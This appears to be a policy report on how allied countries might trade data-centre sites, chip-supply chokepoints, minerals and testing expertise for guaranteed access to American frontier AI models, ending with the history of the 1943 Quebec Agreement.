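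Companies have other reasons to build abroad. Some customers need answers quickly, which favours a nearby data centre, and privacy laws in some countries require local processing. Leicht adds that developers would probably like to spread their political risk beyond one country, but that four years is too long to wait for a site.

Plans for large data centers have begun to shift away from North America. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) counts proposals for sites above 100 megawatts. North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026. The share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%, which implies that the rest of the world, including Australia, rose from 6% to 15%. Many proposed sites are never built.

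A host country offers something American companies need, but it is one of many possible hosts. A company it turns away can build in Texas or Finland instead, so the host's advantage is the time the company would lose by going elsewhere.

### What a gigawatt site requires

The largest AI data centres built so far each have a power capacity of about a gigawatt, the output of a typical nuclear power plant. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits. In September Epoch put the largest operating AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts of power for its computers. By early November Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, but on 27 November Epoch AI's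 *AI data centers updates* revised Colossus 2 up to 1,246. The order of the top two is uncertain because about one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

Epoch puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $47.2 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Most of that buys chips and other computing equipment, which cost much the same everywhere. The host country can influence most of the other inputs a site needs.

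The grid connection usually takes longest. The grid operator has to check whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and often has to build new ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected reports of waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, five to seven in Britain, up to seven in Germany and northern Virginia, and more than two in Queensland. Large transformers alone take over two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five.

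Many developers now generate power on site with gas turbines and connect to the grid later, which can save a year or more. The industry calls this "behind the meter" power. But it costs more and works better for a few hundred megawatts than for a gigawatt. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine manufacturers, says it has already sold its turbines through 2028.

Governments can also do a lot at little expense with permits for land, construction and air pollution. At New Carlisle the construction and air-quality permits went ahead in parallel, and nearly 500 megawatts came online within eighteen months.

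The chips arrive near the end, and exporting them requires the US government's permission. Finally, the site needs protection from thieves, spies and, in some places, drones.

Leicht's benchmark for a large site is 18 to 24 months. He thinks a country that can deliver roughly a gigawatt within one to two years could probably get access parity in return, meaning its users would get the same models at the same time as comparable American users.

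### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the cost of delay by modelling a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over twelve years, adding an estimate of the business's value afterwards, and converting the total to present value. In their model, an American site is worth roughly $10 billion. Opening a year late reduces that value by $543 million, doubling the price of electricity by $441 million, losing typical state tax incentives by $338 million, and a moderate tariff on servers by $172 million. A company should therefore be willing to pay double the American price for power to open a year sooner.

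The results depend on several assumptions. The owner is a large technology company that pays for the site from its own cash. It uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, rents them out at an initial $10 an hour, keeps them busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. Revenue is the same in every country. Each result averages two cases, one in which the company waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts with gas turbines. Future cash flows are discounted by about 6% a year.

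That last assumption accounts for nearly all of the headline result. Delaying $10 billion of value by a year at a 6% discount rate costs about $570 million, whatever the business. The figure is still informative, but it probably understates the urgency for a developer like OpenAI or Anthropic, because it values computing power at its rental price and leaves out what a developer gains by training its next model before its rivals do. The paper also suggests that the results apply roughly in proportion to larger sites, which would put the cost of a year's delay at a gigawatt site above $5 billion.

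The model's estimates of the time from project approval to first operation are less reassuring for allies.

- UAE: 22 months
- United States: 24 months
- Britain: 34 months
- South Korea: 40 months
- Germany: 42 months

Most of the other countries fall between two and three years. These figures exclude early planning, land permits and the additional year or so a site needs to reach full capacity. They are also for a site a tenth the size of the one Leicht has in mind. Few allies would therefore meet his benchmark with a typical project, although an exceptional one might. The timelines outside the United States are based on a handful of projects in each country, and the authors have only moderate-to-low confidence in them.

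A site that is slow to build also falls behind the frontier before it opens. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record would grow about elevenfold in 24 months and 64-fold in 42. This matters most to a country that hopes to host training of the best models, because a developer short of capacity for inference can use a site far below the record.

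### Australia, Norway, Canada and the UAE as hosts

Australia has land, sunshine and stable politics, and it is far from Iran. *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*, published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, says companies such as Anthropic are clamouring to build there. Australia could also serve users in Asia and Oceania faster than the Gulf. But in June Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major cluster of AI chips operating in Australia, and their results put the country between sixth and ninth out of ten.

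The Strategist recommends that Australia host AI training but identifies copyright law as the obstacle, because developers that train on vast quantities of text there risk being sued. Copyright is probably less of a problem for inference, where computing capacity is short, so Australia could start by hosting inference while Parliament debates training. Until it does, Australia will host very little American computing, and a minister's threat to switch it off would carry little weight.

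Norway is not among the ten modelled countries, but Finland, the closest comparison, ranks third or fourth, helped by streamlined permits, plentiful wind power and a cool climate. Norway has similar advantages and a sovereign wealth fund twice the size of Saudi Arabia's, but has gained little from them so far. Leicht says that the Stargate Norway project contained the beginnings of a bargain over access, but that its negotiators agreed terms before the need for guaranteed access was acute. OpenAI has since given up part of the project to Microsoft.

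Canada ranks in the top four, along with Finland, the United States and the UAE. It has abundant hydroelectric power and would overtake the United States if American projects slowed by a year. Local opposition and queues for grid connections could well cause such a delay. But Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, so Washington could retaliate against almost any part of its economy.

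The UAE is the fastest builder in the model. Its government can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first. Epoch listed OpenAI's Stargate UAE as operational at 200 megawatts on 1 December 2026, about a year and a half after President Trump announced the American deal to build AI data centres in the Emirates. The UAE also has plenty of capital. But the Gulf states generated about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States, and war has made the region a riskier place to build. If a prolonged war delays construction by a year, the UAE falls from first place to sixth in the model.

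The UAE's experience also shows that a good site may give a country little leverage. According to Leicht, the Emiratis had so much trouble persuading Washington to let them have the chips at all that they were in no position to ask for more. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the relationship asymmetric interdependence. The United States relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly, while the Gulf relies on the United States for the technology that makes its data centres useful.

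Every host depends to some degree on Washington. Nvidia's chips are American exports, so the US government can decide who may buy them and on what terms. The diffusion rule treated close allies more leniently than the UAE, but its repeal left those allies without a promise of access, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter. Chips already in Norway will keep working, but they will be out of date in about four years, and their replacements will also need US permission for export.

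### How much leverage a data centre gives its host

Phillips-Robins and colleagues are optimistic about what hosts can gain. A government can tax and inspect a data centre on its territory, and can negotiate more easily with a company that has already sunk money there. They compare a group of hosts to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and suggest that even a single-digit percentage of world supply would be enough to do real damage if the hosts could credibly take it offline.

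If AI needs 100 gigawatts by 2030, a one-gigawatt site would supply 1% of that, and a 5% share would take five such sites, at a cost of roughly $190 billion at Epoch's prices. American companies might pay for them, but would be unlikely to do so in a country that talked about turning them off. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht doubts that computing capacity is a convincing national strategy by itself, and asks whether the UAE or any other country can become an "AI oil state". Unlike oil that an exporter leaves in the ground, chips lose value while they sit idle.

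Closing a working data centre would also lose the host tax revenue, cut off its own companies if they used the site, and deter other investors. Withholding the next site would do the host much less harm. A government can delay a permit or give the last available grid connection to somebody else without breaking a contract or seizing anything. Norway and Canada are well placed to do this because they can sell their electricity to other customers. The leverage lasts only while companies want to expand and other hosts are slower, which is a good argument for settling the terms of access before construction starts.

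### Attack, theft and foreign courts

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. The strikes cut power and damaged the buildings, and fire-suppression systems soaked some of the equipment. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian state media justified the attack on the Bahrain site by saying it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE by name. The price of war insurance in the Gulf reportedly rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

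Data centres are hard to hide, and an attacker can take a whole cluster offline by disabling its transformers, generators or cooling, without destroying the chips. Companies can reinforce the buildings, put them underground or install air defences, but Brookings doubts that any of this would reliably stop sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones.

Theft is a risk in safer countries too. A model's weights have to be on the computers that run it, so thieves could steal them even from a site used only for inference. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, China and Russia are likely to try to steal from such sites or sabotage them. An insider could copy files or tamper with equipment. Someone could also steal the hardware, since common Nvidia chips are small enough to smuggle.

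American sites are vulnerable too. In 2025 Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described two incidents that the security consultancy Gladstone AI had learned of from officials and data-centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. In the other, an attack on a single component would have shut a similar site for months had it succeeded. An ally's sites therefore need to be only about as secure as American ones to be a reasonable choice.

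Washington also worries that a host country's courts and intelligence agencies may be able to compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Even close allies' laws don't always suit the United States. Brookings also warns that host countries could gain structural leverage over American decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend this same leverage to allies, but an ally that advertises it will strengthen the case of Americans who want to keep the most valuable computing in the United States.

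Brookings suggests deciding which work can go to which countries and under what conditions. Australia, Canada and Norway should do well under such a scheme because they are far from the fighting in the Gulf and have long records of handling American secrets. Their advantage over the UAE is probably larger for sensitive work than for ordinary commercial inference, where speed and price matter more.

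### Lithography, memory and materials

The Netherlands has by far the strongest chokepoint of any middle power, measured by how much the input is needed and how long it would take to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. No American company could supply a replacement for many years.

The commentator guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in the negotiations over export controls, and in fact attracted more American pressure, because Washington can escalate in other areas, such as security, finance and trade. This is an opinion essay without figures, and nobody knows what the United States would have demanded if the Netherlands didn't have ASML. But the argument fits Farrell and Newman's account, in which power comes from authority over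 hubs, since the United States has several hubs and the Netherlands has only one.

Dutch authority over ASML is also incomplete. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls can cover goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology. ASML's machines contain American technology, so Washington can restrict their export too. The Dutch government can still refuse an export licence. But if it blocked exports of new machines, ASML would lose revenue immediately, while American AI companies would feel the shortage only gradually because existing chip factories would keep running.

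South Korea's asset is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of it. Micron, an American company, also makes it but could not quickly replace the Korean supply, because a new memory factory takes years to build. A Korean embargo would hurt sooner than a Dutch one, because every new AI processor needs memory. It would also hurt South Korea badly, since chips are its most important export and American troops help defend it. A Korean government is unlikely to impose one over access to an AI model, even Mythos.

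Japan makes chip-manufacturing equipment and many of the specialised chemicals that chip factories use, including the light-sensitive coatings for lithography. Factories can't easily switch suppliers, because a new supplier's chemicals have to meet exacting standards before they can be used in production. Japan's companies are spread over many small stages of the supply chain, which makes their position less visible than ASML's and harder for a minister to use as leverage. Japan also relies on American protection.

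These countries might do better by offering additional help than by threatening to restrict supply. They could give American companies priority in a shortage, expand production of a scarce component, or coordinate export controls on China, and ask for access to frontier AI in return. The United States would have a reason to agree even if it did not believe they would impose an embargo.

### Minerals, industrial data and testing

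Australia and Canada have major reserves of many critical minerals, the metals and other materials that electronics and weapons require. The main problem for the United States is that China dominates the processing. A refinery in Australia would therefore help the United States far more than an Australian mine that ships its ore to China. The United States and Australia signed a minerals framework in October 2025, and minerals are also part of Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on the security of AI supply chains launched that December. Australia has therefore already promised some of what it might have traded for access to AI. It would also hesitate to withhold minerals, because its American customers might then depend even more on China.

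Industrial data is a more speculative offer. In an essay written before the June cut-off, Leicht argues that as intelligence becomes cheap, whatever else production requires becomes more valuable. If AI makes factories much more productive, the United States has more to gain from an ally with good factories. Germany and Japan have such factories and years of records of how their machines operate. South Korea and Japan are strong in robotics.

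The argument that allies can trade inputs for access depends on AI remaining short of physical capacity, and on American industry failing to fill the gap by itself. Governments also may not control what they would offer. Data belongs to companies, and a German carmaker that wants a better model will probably make its own deal with OpenAI, leaving the German government with nothing to trade. Leicht advises governments to negotiate early because he expects the terms to get worse as AI grows.

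Britain's best asset is people who know how to test frontier models, most of whom work at AISI. Developers want their findings, and Britain could stop providing them immediately at almost no financial cost. But the US Commerce Department has its own testing centre. AISI also needs early access to models to keep its expertise current, so refusing to test would damage the institute first.

Australia's expertise in rules and standards is worth even less. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Wedding Photo in Beijing* argues that safety principles have influence in forums where the rules are still undecided, but much less where governments settle them through export licences and access to compute. Its example is from 2026, when the US approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Washington and Beijing settled this between themselves, and Australia's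 ethics guidelines played no part in the decision.

### The assets compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. "Replacement" is the time the United States or its companies would need to find an adequate substitute.

| What the ally offers | American need | Replacement | Can the government withhold it? | Cost to the ally of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian data-centre sites | Moderate, rising | About 2–3 years | Future sites only; little is running | Low before construction, high after |
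| Norwegian sites and power | Moderate | About 2–3 years | Yes, through permits and grid connections | Low before construction; power has other buyers |
| Canadian sites and power | Moderate to high | About 2–3 years | Yes, through permits and grid connections | High if Washington retaliates on trade |
| UAE sites and capital | High for fast expansion | About 2 years | Yes, but Washington controls the chips | High; it could lose future chips |
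| Dutch lithography machines | Very high | Many years | Partly; US rules also apply | Very high |
| South Korean memory | Very high | Several years | Partly; US rules may also apply | Very high |
| Japanese equipment and materials | High | Several years | Partly; many companies are involved | High |
| Australian and Canadian minerals | High, above all if processed outside China | Years | Yes | Moderate to high; China may gain |
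| German and Japanese industrial data | Uncertain | Uncertain | Weakly; companies own it | Moderate |
| British model testing | Moderate | Months to years | Yes | Low in money, high in lost access |

No input in the table is strong on all four tests. Allies would suffer most from withholding the inputs the United States needs most, and Washington often has legal authority over those products as well. Sites are easier to withhold but also easier to replace. A host country can improve its position by building faster, but the Netherlands can do little about American authority over ASML's technology.

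Guywj proposes that allies pool their assets. A coalition that held lithography, memory, chip equipment, energy and testing expertise could threaten a larger loss than any member could alone. It would also do better on the second and fourth tests, since the United States would have fewer alternatives and the members would share the damage from American retaliation. But the United States could offer one member a private deal, and the member with the most valuable chokepoint would get the most tempting offer. Guywj concedes that Washington might break up the coalition one ally at a time.

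## Trading compute for guaranteed access

Washington could probably break up a coalition of allies, but a single government can try a smaller deal, offering an American AI company a good site for a data centre in return for guaranteed access to the company's models. Anton Leicht calls this compute-for-access and considers it the best general option for countries that need frontier AI and can't build it. The guarantee he has in mind is access parity, which no published agreement includes yet.

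### How compute-for-access would work

Leicht outlined the deal in *Cut Off* after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and he filled in the details in his interview with 80,000 Hours. The deal has four steps.

1. The host government offers land, fast permits, a grid connection and perhaps cheap electricity.
2. The company pays for the data centre and promises in writing that the host's market will get each model when the American market does.
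3. The contract sets a penalty. If the company breaks its promise, it loses the power supply and is left with a building full of idle chips.
4. If Washington later restricts foreign access, the company stands to lose money by complying, so it has a reason to lobby for an exemption.

The fourth step distinguishes the idea from an ordinary investment deal, because an ally's ambassador would no longer be the only person asking the Commerce Department for an exception. Leicht expects Anthropic, Nvidia and others to tell the administration that they want to honour their contracts abroad and keep their gigawatts of capacity there. He thinks narrow exemptions for allies are fairly easy to get once somebody in the discussions has a small incentive to think, "Maybe we don't screw over our allies in this moment."

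The host needs the penalty to apply even when the US government orders the company to cut off access. Commercial contracts often excuse a party that a government has prevented from performing. Under such a clause, the company could cut off the host on US orders and keep its electricity, so it would lose most of its reason to lobby. Investors will want compensation for the risk of being penalized for a government's decision, and Leicht accepts that the host's offer would have to be generous enough to cover it.

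He prefers a deal with a company to one with the US government, because the government can go back on a technology agreement over an unrelated quarrel, as Britain found when American negotiators brought up food standards. The companies also need computing power more urgently than Washington does. They have another motive for such a deal, according to an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. A company with data centres in several countries is in a stronger position when its own government threatens it, as happened to Anthropic in a dispute over mass surveillance.

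### Keohane on small allies

Allies used American interests in this way long before AI. In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), the political scientist Robert Keohane described how weak countries influenced the United States both by bargaining with its government as a whole and by finding agencies and interest groups that shared some of their aims. His examples of countries that took advantage of the US government's size and diversity included Spain, Nationalist China, Israel and Canada. Spain hosted bases that the American armed forces wanted to keep, which gave it supporters in the Pentagon. When the two countries negotiated over the bases, Spain apparently had one policy while Washington was divided.

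James's *Influencing the United States* sorts the tactics of junior allies into bargaining, lobbying (direct, indirect or through a diaspora), and political and institutional bonding. Trading compute for access combines the first two, since the host country bargains with a company so that the company will lobby the US government on its behalf.

The comparison with Spain also shows a weakness. The Pentagon used the Spanish bases and was part of the government that made the decision, whereas a company that owns a data centre has to persuade officials who would lose nothing directly if the host switched it off. Dario Amodei's appeals to senior officials did not stop the June order. The companies may not act together either. Amazon shares the huge Indiana site with Anthropic, yet Amazon's researchers wrote the report that led to the order.

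### The bargain in numbers

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal, and so the least it should accept. Its gain is how much a deal improves on that option. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two rational bargainers would choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. When the two sides can pay each other and one gets *x* of a joint gain *G*, the product is *x*(*G* − *x*). This is largest when *x* is half of *G*, so they split the joint gain equally.

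Suppose a host country is negotiating with a frontier AI company, or lab. All figures are invented and in billions of dollars a year.

| | Lab | Host |
|---|---|---|
| What the deal provides | Site worth 6 | Guaranteed access worth 5 |
| What the deal costs | 0.5 for the guarantee | 1 for hosting |
| Outside option | Next-best site worth 4 | Ordinary access worth 2 |
| Gain before any payment | 1.5 | 2.0 |

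The joint gain is 3.5, so each side should get 1.75. The host gains slightly more from the exchange, so it would pay the lab 0.25 to make the gains equal, perhaps through cheaper electricity. With the outside options added back, the host ends up with 3.75 and the lab with 5.75.

Outside options affect the result as much as assets do. If another country offered the lab a site worth 5, the host's total would fall from 3.75 to 3.25. If open models improved until ordinary access was worth 3, the joint gain would shrink to 2.5, but the host's total would rise to 4.25. A country can therefore improve its position by needing the deal less. Forethought applies this reasoning in its most extreme form, arguing that allies should be willing to turn to China if the United States denies them the access their security requires.

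Now suppose there is a 50% chance that Washington blocks the guaranteed access. The host would then have an even chance of getting access worth 5 or only the ordinary access worth 2, so the guarantee is worth 3.5 on average. Before any payment, the host's gain falls to 0.5 and the lab's stays at 1.5, so the joint gain falls to 2.0, or 1.0 each. (The result is the same if Washington would block ordinary access too, because the host would have lost that without a deal.) The lab should now pay the host 0.5, instead of the other way round. A government that expects American interference should therefore want more of its return in money or cheap computing and less in promised access.

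The guarantee is worth including only if the probability of a block, *p*, is below five-sixths. A plain lease produces a joint gain of 1, because the site is worth 2 more to the lab than its alternative and the host loses 1 by providing it. The deal with a guarantee produces a joint gain of 3.5 − 3*p*.

These calculations assume that the host leaves the site running after a block. If the host cuts off the power, the lab has to move to its next-best site and loses 2 a year, and considerably more while that site is being built. An exemption is worth about that much to the lab, so the loss roughly indicates how hard it would lobby for one. If lobbying cut the chance of a block from 50% to 25%, the joint gain would recover from 2.0 to 2.75.

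### What governments and labs have signed

On 1 April 2026 Amodei and Tim Ayres, Australia's industry minister, signed the *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) in Canberra. The two sides intend to hold technical exchanges involving Australia's AI Safety Institute, study AI's effects on the economy and forecast the region's infrastructure needs. Anthropic also agreed to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations of data-centre developers. The clause closest to a promise of access is Anthropic's stated intention to take steps towards benefiting local industry and researchers "through access to its infrastructure". No clause covers release dates, prices or restricted models. The memorandum has no legal effect and commits neither party to future arrangements. Australia promised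 Anthropic no special treatment in procurement, grants or regulation.

Six days later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and left Australia out of the first group.

Guaranteed access may not have been one of the government's aims. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting Brief* (2026) was prepared for ministers about to meet Amodei and later released with some passages blacked out. The legible text under "What we want" lists three aims: to encourage Anthropic's investment, recognise the signing of the memorandum and stress the importance of managing AI's effects on Australia. Officials expected the memorandum to work like a "head agreement", under which departments could make detailed deals on subjects such as AI safety or the public service's use of AI. An access guarantee could be one of these deals.

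Canberra did bargain over the conditions for data centres. Three weeks before the signing, a senior official wrote to Anthropic to discuss how the memorandum could recognise the government's new Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers. Another set of released papers, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), shows that officials had consulted Anthropic while drafting those Expectations. The officials were worried about energy and household bills, a reasonable focus in March, when Australians could buy every model Anthropic sold. Anthropic (2026) described safety cooperation as central to the agreement, and announced A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions on the same day.

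Britain has done somewhat better. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a United States Studies Centre report, found that Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each commit the lab to deploying AI within government. But they only partly cover secure government use and set no conditions for the wider British market. Australia's memorandum with Microsoft concerns investment and the data-centre Expectations. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that access parity was not yet part of any deal, including those in Norway and the UAE, though he expects future deals to include it.

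Anthropic's first Australian lease would have been an obvious place to start trading compute for guaranteed access. In September the company agreed to take space at Western Downs Digital Park, on farmland about 250 kilometres west of Brisbane. Constantin (2026), in *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027*, puts the project's value at about A$32 billion and its planned computing load at 1.44 gigawatts. All 163 data centres now operating in Australia total about 1.6 gigawatts. The site will mainly run inference, according to 李, in *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. Anthropic signed the lease with a Singaporean developer, Zerra DC, so a guarantee would need a separate agreement with the Australian government. Neither account mentions any promise to Australia about models.

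### The Studies Centre's plan for Australia

Merchant argues that Australia cannot become self-sufficient in AI and should manage its dependence on the United States instead of accepting whatever terms it gets by default. She wants Australia to have unrestricted access to models as capable as those the United States has at home, and American companies to provide enough inference capacity inside Australia for sensitive work. Under her plan, Canberra would negotiate at three levels.

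- The US government would exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models. Merchant cites a precedent from AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, under which Washington certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and allowed defence trade without licences.
- The labs would give the Australian government new models promptly, including on classified networks. Australian businesses would get the same capabilities as American ones, at the same time and with a ceiling on prices.
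- The large cloud companies would commit to the capacity, continuity and price of inference for sensitive government and commercial work. In return they would get planning approvals and access to the grid.

Under the third arrangement, a company that applied to build a large data centre might have to reserve part of it for government departments and hospitals at an agreed price. This addresses a real dependence, since Amazon will run Australia's A$2 billion Top Secret cloud, which should open in 2027, and the government has no alternative at that level of classification. But the arrangement would guarantee only computers, so without the second arrangement, Australia could have plenty of reserved chips but no model better than last year's to run on them.

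Merchant also disagrees with Forethought about threats. She thinks it is incoherent for a close ally to threaten to withhold its assets, because Washington values those assets for being embedded in the alliance. She argues that Australia should instead become too useful to exclude, as it has in defence. She would have Australia refine more gallium, a metal used in chips, raising its share of supply outside China from a projected 32% to 55%, and have its AI Safety Institute specialise in national security. Yet her third arrangement depends on withholding, because a company that refuses the terms doesn't get its permit. The two positions are compatible if Australia is firm with companies and accommodating with the US government, which is roughly what Leicht would do too.

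A more practical difficulty is that Canberra doesn't control most of the approvals. Merchant would use the Australian Standards for AI, mandatory rules that Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced in July in *AI in Australia's interests* and that the government plans to legislate in early 2027. The standards would complement the states' planning processes, so a state could still refuse a project that Canberra wanted. In a speech quoted in Furze's *Australia Just Set the Terms for AI* (2026), Albanese argued that AI's need for land, energy and computing power let Australia set terms, provided it did so before companies built. But *Getting it right* (2026), the consultation paper that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published afterwards, proposes requirements for large data centres on energy, water, costs to consumers, community engagement and skills, and none on access to models.

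Queensland has already used that freedom. On 30 November it told the local council to pause its decision on Western Downs for 60 business days, which pushes a ruling into 2027. The state is finishing rules on electricity, water and community support, and plans to take over approvals from regional councils. Constantin, citing Reuters, reports that residents overwhelmingly oppose the project. The pause shows that an Australian government can delay a site Anthropic wants, but Queensland is using that power on behalf of nearby residents. Canberra's chance to use similar power is the foreign-investment review, which the lease still has to pass. Keohane's small allies did well because they were united while Washington was divided, but in this case Australia is the one divided.

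The labs want a different exchange. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia AI copyright fight* that Anthropic and others were offering data centres worth billions of dollars in return for a copyright exception that would let them train on Australian work. Merchant also wants Australia to host training, because India and Japan have attracted more investment from the big cloud companies than Australia has, and Australia is only one of several places to put inference.

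Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reported that officials made a similar case to a parliamentary inquiry in September. Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate, said her agency already had the most advanced models available, but that this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". She suggested that Australia could require companies that train models there to let the government test their newest models early. Early testing would be worth more than market parity, which begins only when a model goes on sale.

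If Australia changes its copyright rules, it should ask for something in return. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* proposes a permit that would give companies legal certainty and help getting electricity sooner. Companies would pay a fee, let Australian rights holders opt out, and meet other conditions in the national interest. Access parity could be one of those conditions.

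### What access parity would leave out

A contract between Anthropic and Australia would not bind the US government. If the Commerce Department required a licence to supply a model, Anthropic could not legally supply it without one, whatever the contract said. Australia could enforce the penalty but would still not get the model. Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI officer, told the September inquiry that his department couldn't rely on offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". Running the model in Australia would protect the Signals Directorate against a severed cable, but Merchant warns that Washington could order American cloud companies to restrict computing they already operate in Australia.

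Leicht replies that parity is mainly insurance against an economic gap, in which American firms have abundant frontier AI and allied firms don't. If a model is safe enough to sell to every company in the United States, he argues, the security case for keeping it from British companies can't be strong. When 80,000 Hours raised the June cut-off, he called it a red herring, because nobody had Fable 5 at the time and so Britain had no less access than America.

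That is true of the outcome, but the order itself barred only foreigners. Americans and foreigners were treated the same only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were which, and that may not be true next time. The US government has therefore already ordered the unequal treatment that Leicht considers unlikely.

Market parity also excludes models that never reach the market. Leicht concedes that a data centre gives an ally much less influence over restricted programmes such as Glasswing, and even less over models for government use. To join a restricted programme, an ally's companies would have to meet security standards that cover their ties to China and would probably come from Washington. His interviewer, Tom Reed, mentioned a Wired report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration alleged had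 such ties. The exclusion is a serious limitation because network defenders have the most to lose from delay and often need the restricted models. For them, Leicht relies mainly on shared security standards, with the data centre as a small extra inducement.

Labs may not sell their best models at all. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A lab that did so could fully honour a parity clause while its own researchers used a far better model. In the worked example, if this reduced the value of guaranteed access to the host from 5 to 3, the joint gain would drop from 3.5 to 1.5. A host could ask for parity with the lab's own staff or with the US government, but a lab that thought a model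 too dangerous to sell would be very unlikely to agree to send it abroad.

Two customers can have the same model on very different terms. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* identifies three risks for countries that import AI: suppliers can raise prices, limit supply or cut it off. A promise of simultaneous release addresses only the last. A lab short of chips could launch in Sydney and San Francisco on the same morning, then give Sydney slower service and lower usage limits. A useful clause would have to define price and capacity as well as the release date, and the host would need some way to check that the lab was meeting those terms.

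### Whether the deal deepens dependence

Caffarra objects to the whole approach. Her October essay replies to Leicht's *Alliance Engine*, which extends the bargain from data centres to factories. In her summary, Leicht accepts that hosting foreign data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy" and proposes that Europe also combine its industrial data and expertise with American models. Governments would encourage joint ventures with the labs, subsidise them and relax rules on industrial data. The Americans and European factories would then depend on each other equally, so neither side could easily exploit the other. Allies would get a share of the growth from AI and some leverage over the companies that develop it.

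Caffarra, who has worked on major competition cases, asks who would control the combined system and keep the profits. In her view, Europe has already lost this contest once, in cloud computing, and integrating its factories with American models would extend the same dependence to manufacturing. Contracts won't prevent that, she argues, because the stronger party can change the terms later. She wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and models. She also rejects the term "middle power", which she thinks casts Europe as a supplicant before negotiations start.

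Caffarra and Leicht disagree over which side will find it harder to leave, and the worked example shows how the answer changes each side's total. Suppose that after some years the host's companies have rebuilt their operations around the lab's models, so that the host's outside option falls from 2 to 0. If the two sides renegotiate with nothing else changed, the host's total falls from 3.75 to 2.75 and the lab's rises from 5.75 to 6.75, as Caffarra predicts. But if the lab has become equally dependent and its outside option has also fallen by 2, both totals return to their original values, as Leicht expects.

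Leicht's argument is stronger when the deal covers only a data centre. The lab has spent billions on a building it can't move, while a bank in the host country can switch to another company's model at moderate cost. Caffarra is more convincing about factories. A carmaker that has redesigned its production around one lab's model and given that lab its data would struggle to switch, while the lab could sell what it had learned to other carmakers. Neither has evidence from an actual deal.

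Leicht himself advises importers to avoid depending on one supplier by building data centres that can serve more than one company's models and software that can switch between them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that countries which can't match the superpowers need enough portability, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from turning into subordination. It also argues that their best opportunity is in industrial AI, where Caffarra thinks they have most to lose. A government could follow both pieces of advice by hosting the labs' data centres now and letting its manufacturers test several models, while keeping their production data at home until a lab offered something for it in writing.

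## How allies won and lost a seat in nuclear policy

A contract for computing power may get a country better models, but it doesn't oblige Washington to consult that country before issuing its next order. Allies have sought a right to be consulted before, over nuclear weapons. Britain got a veto over the atomic bomb in 1943 and lost it within five years. Belgium supplied uranium but never got a seat. NATO members without nuclear weapons got a committee that still meets, and Australia got its own staff inside an American spy base. Comparing these cases helps identify what turns a contribution into a standing seat.

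### The Quebec Agreement

Britain had an early lead in the theory of the bomb. In March 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need as little as 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. British scientists persuaded the Americans to take the idea seriously and later joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Canada contributed uranium and a laboratory in Montreal. By 1943 the United States was paying for nearly all the factories.

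Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. The text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), gave each country a veto over the other's use of atomic weapons: "we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent". Neither country could pass information to others without the other's consent either. In exchange, Churchill let the US President decide what share of the post-war commercial benefits would be fair for Britain.

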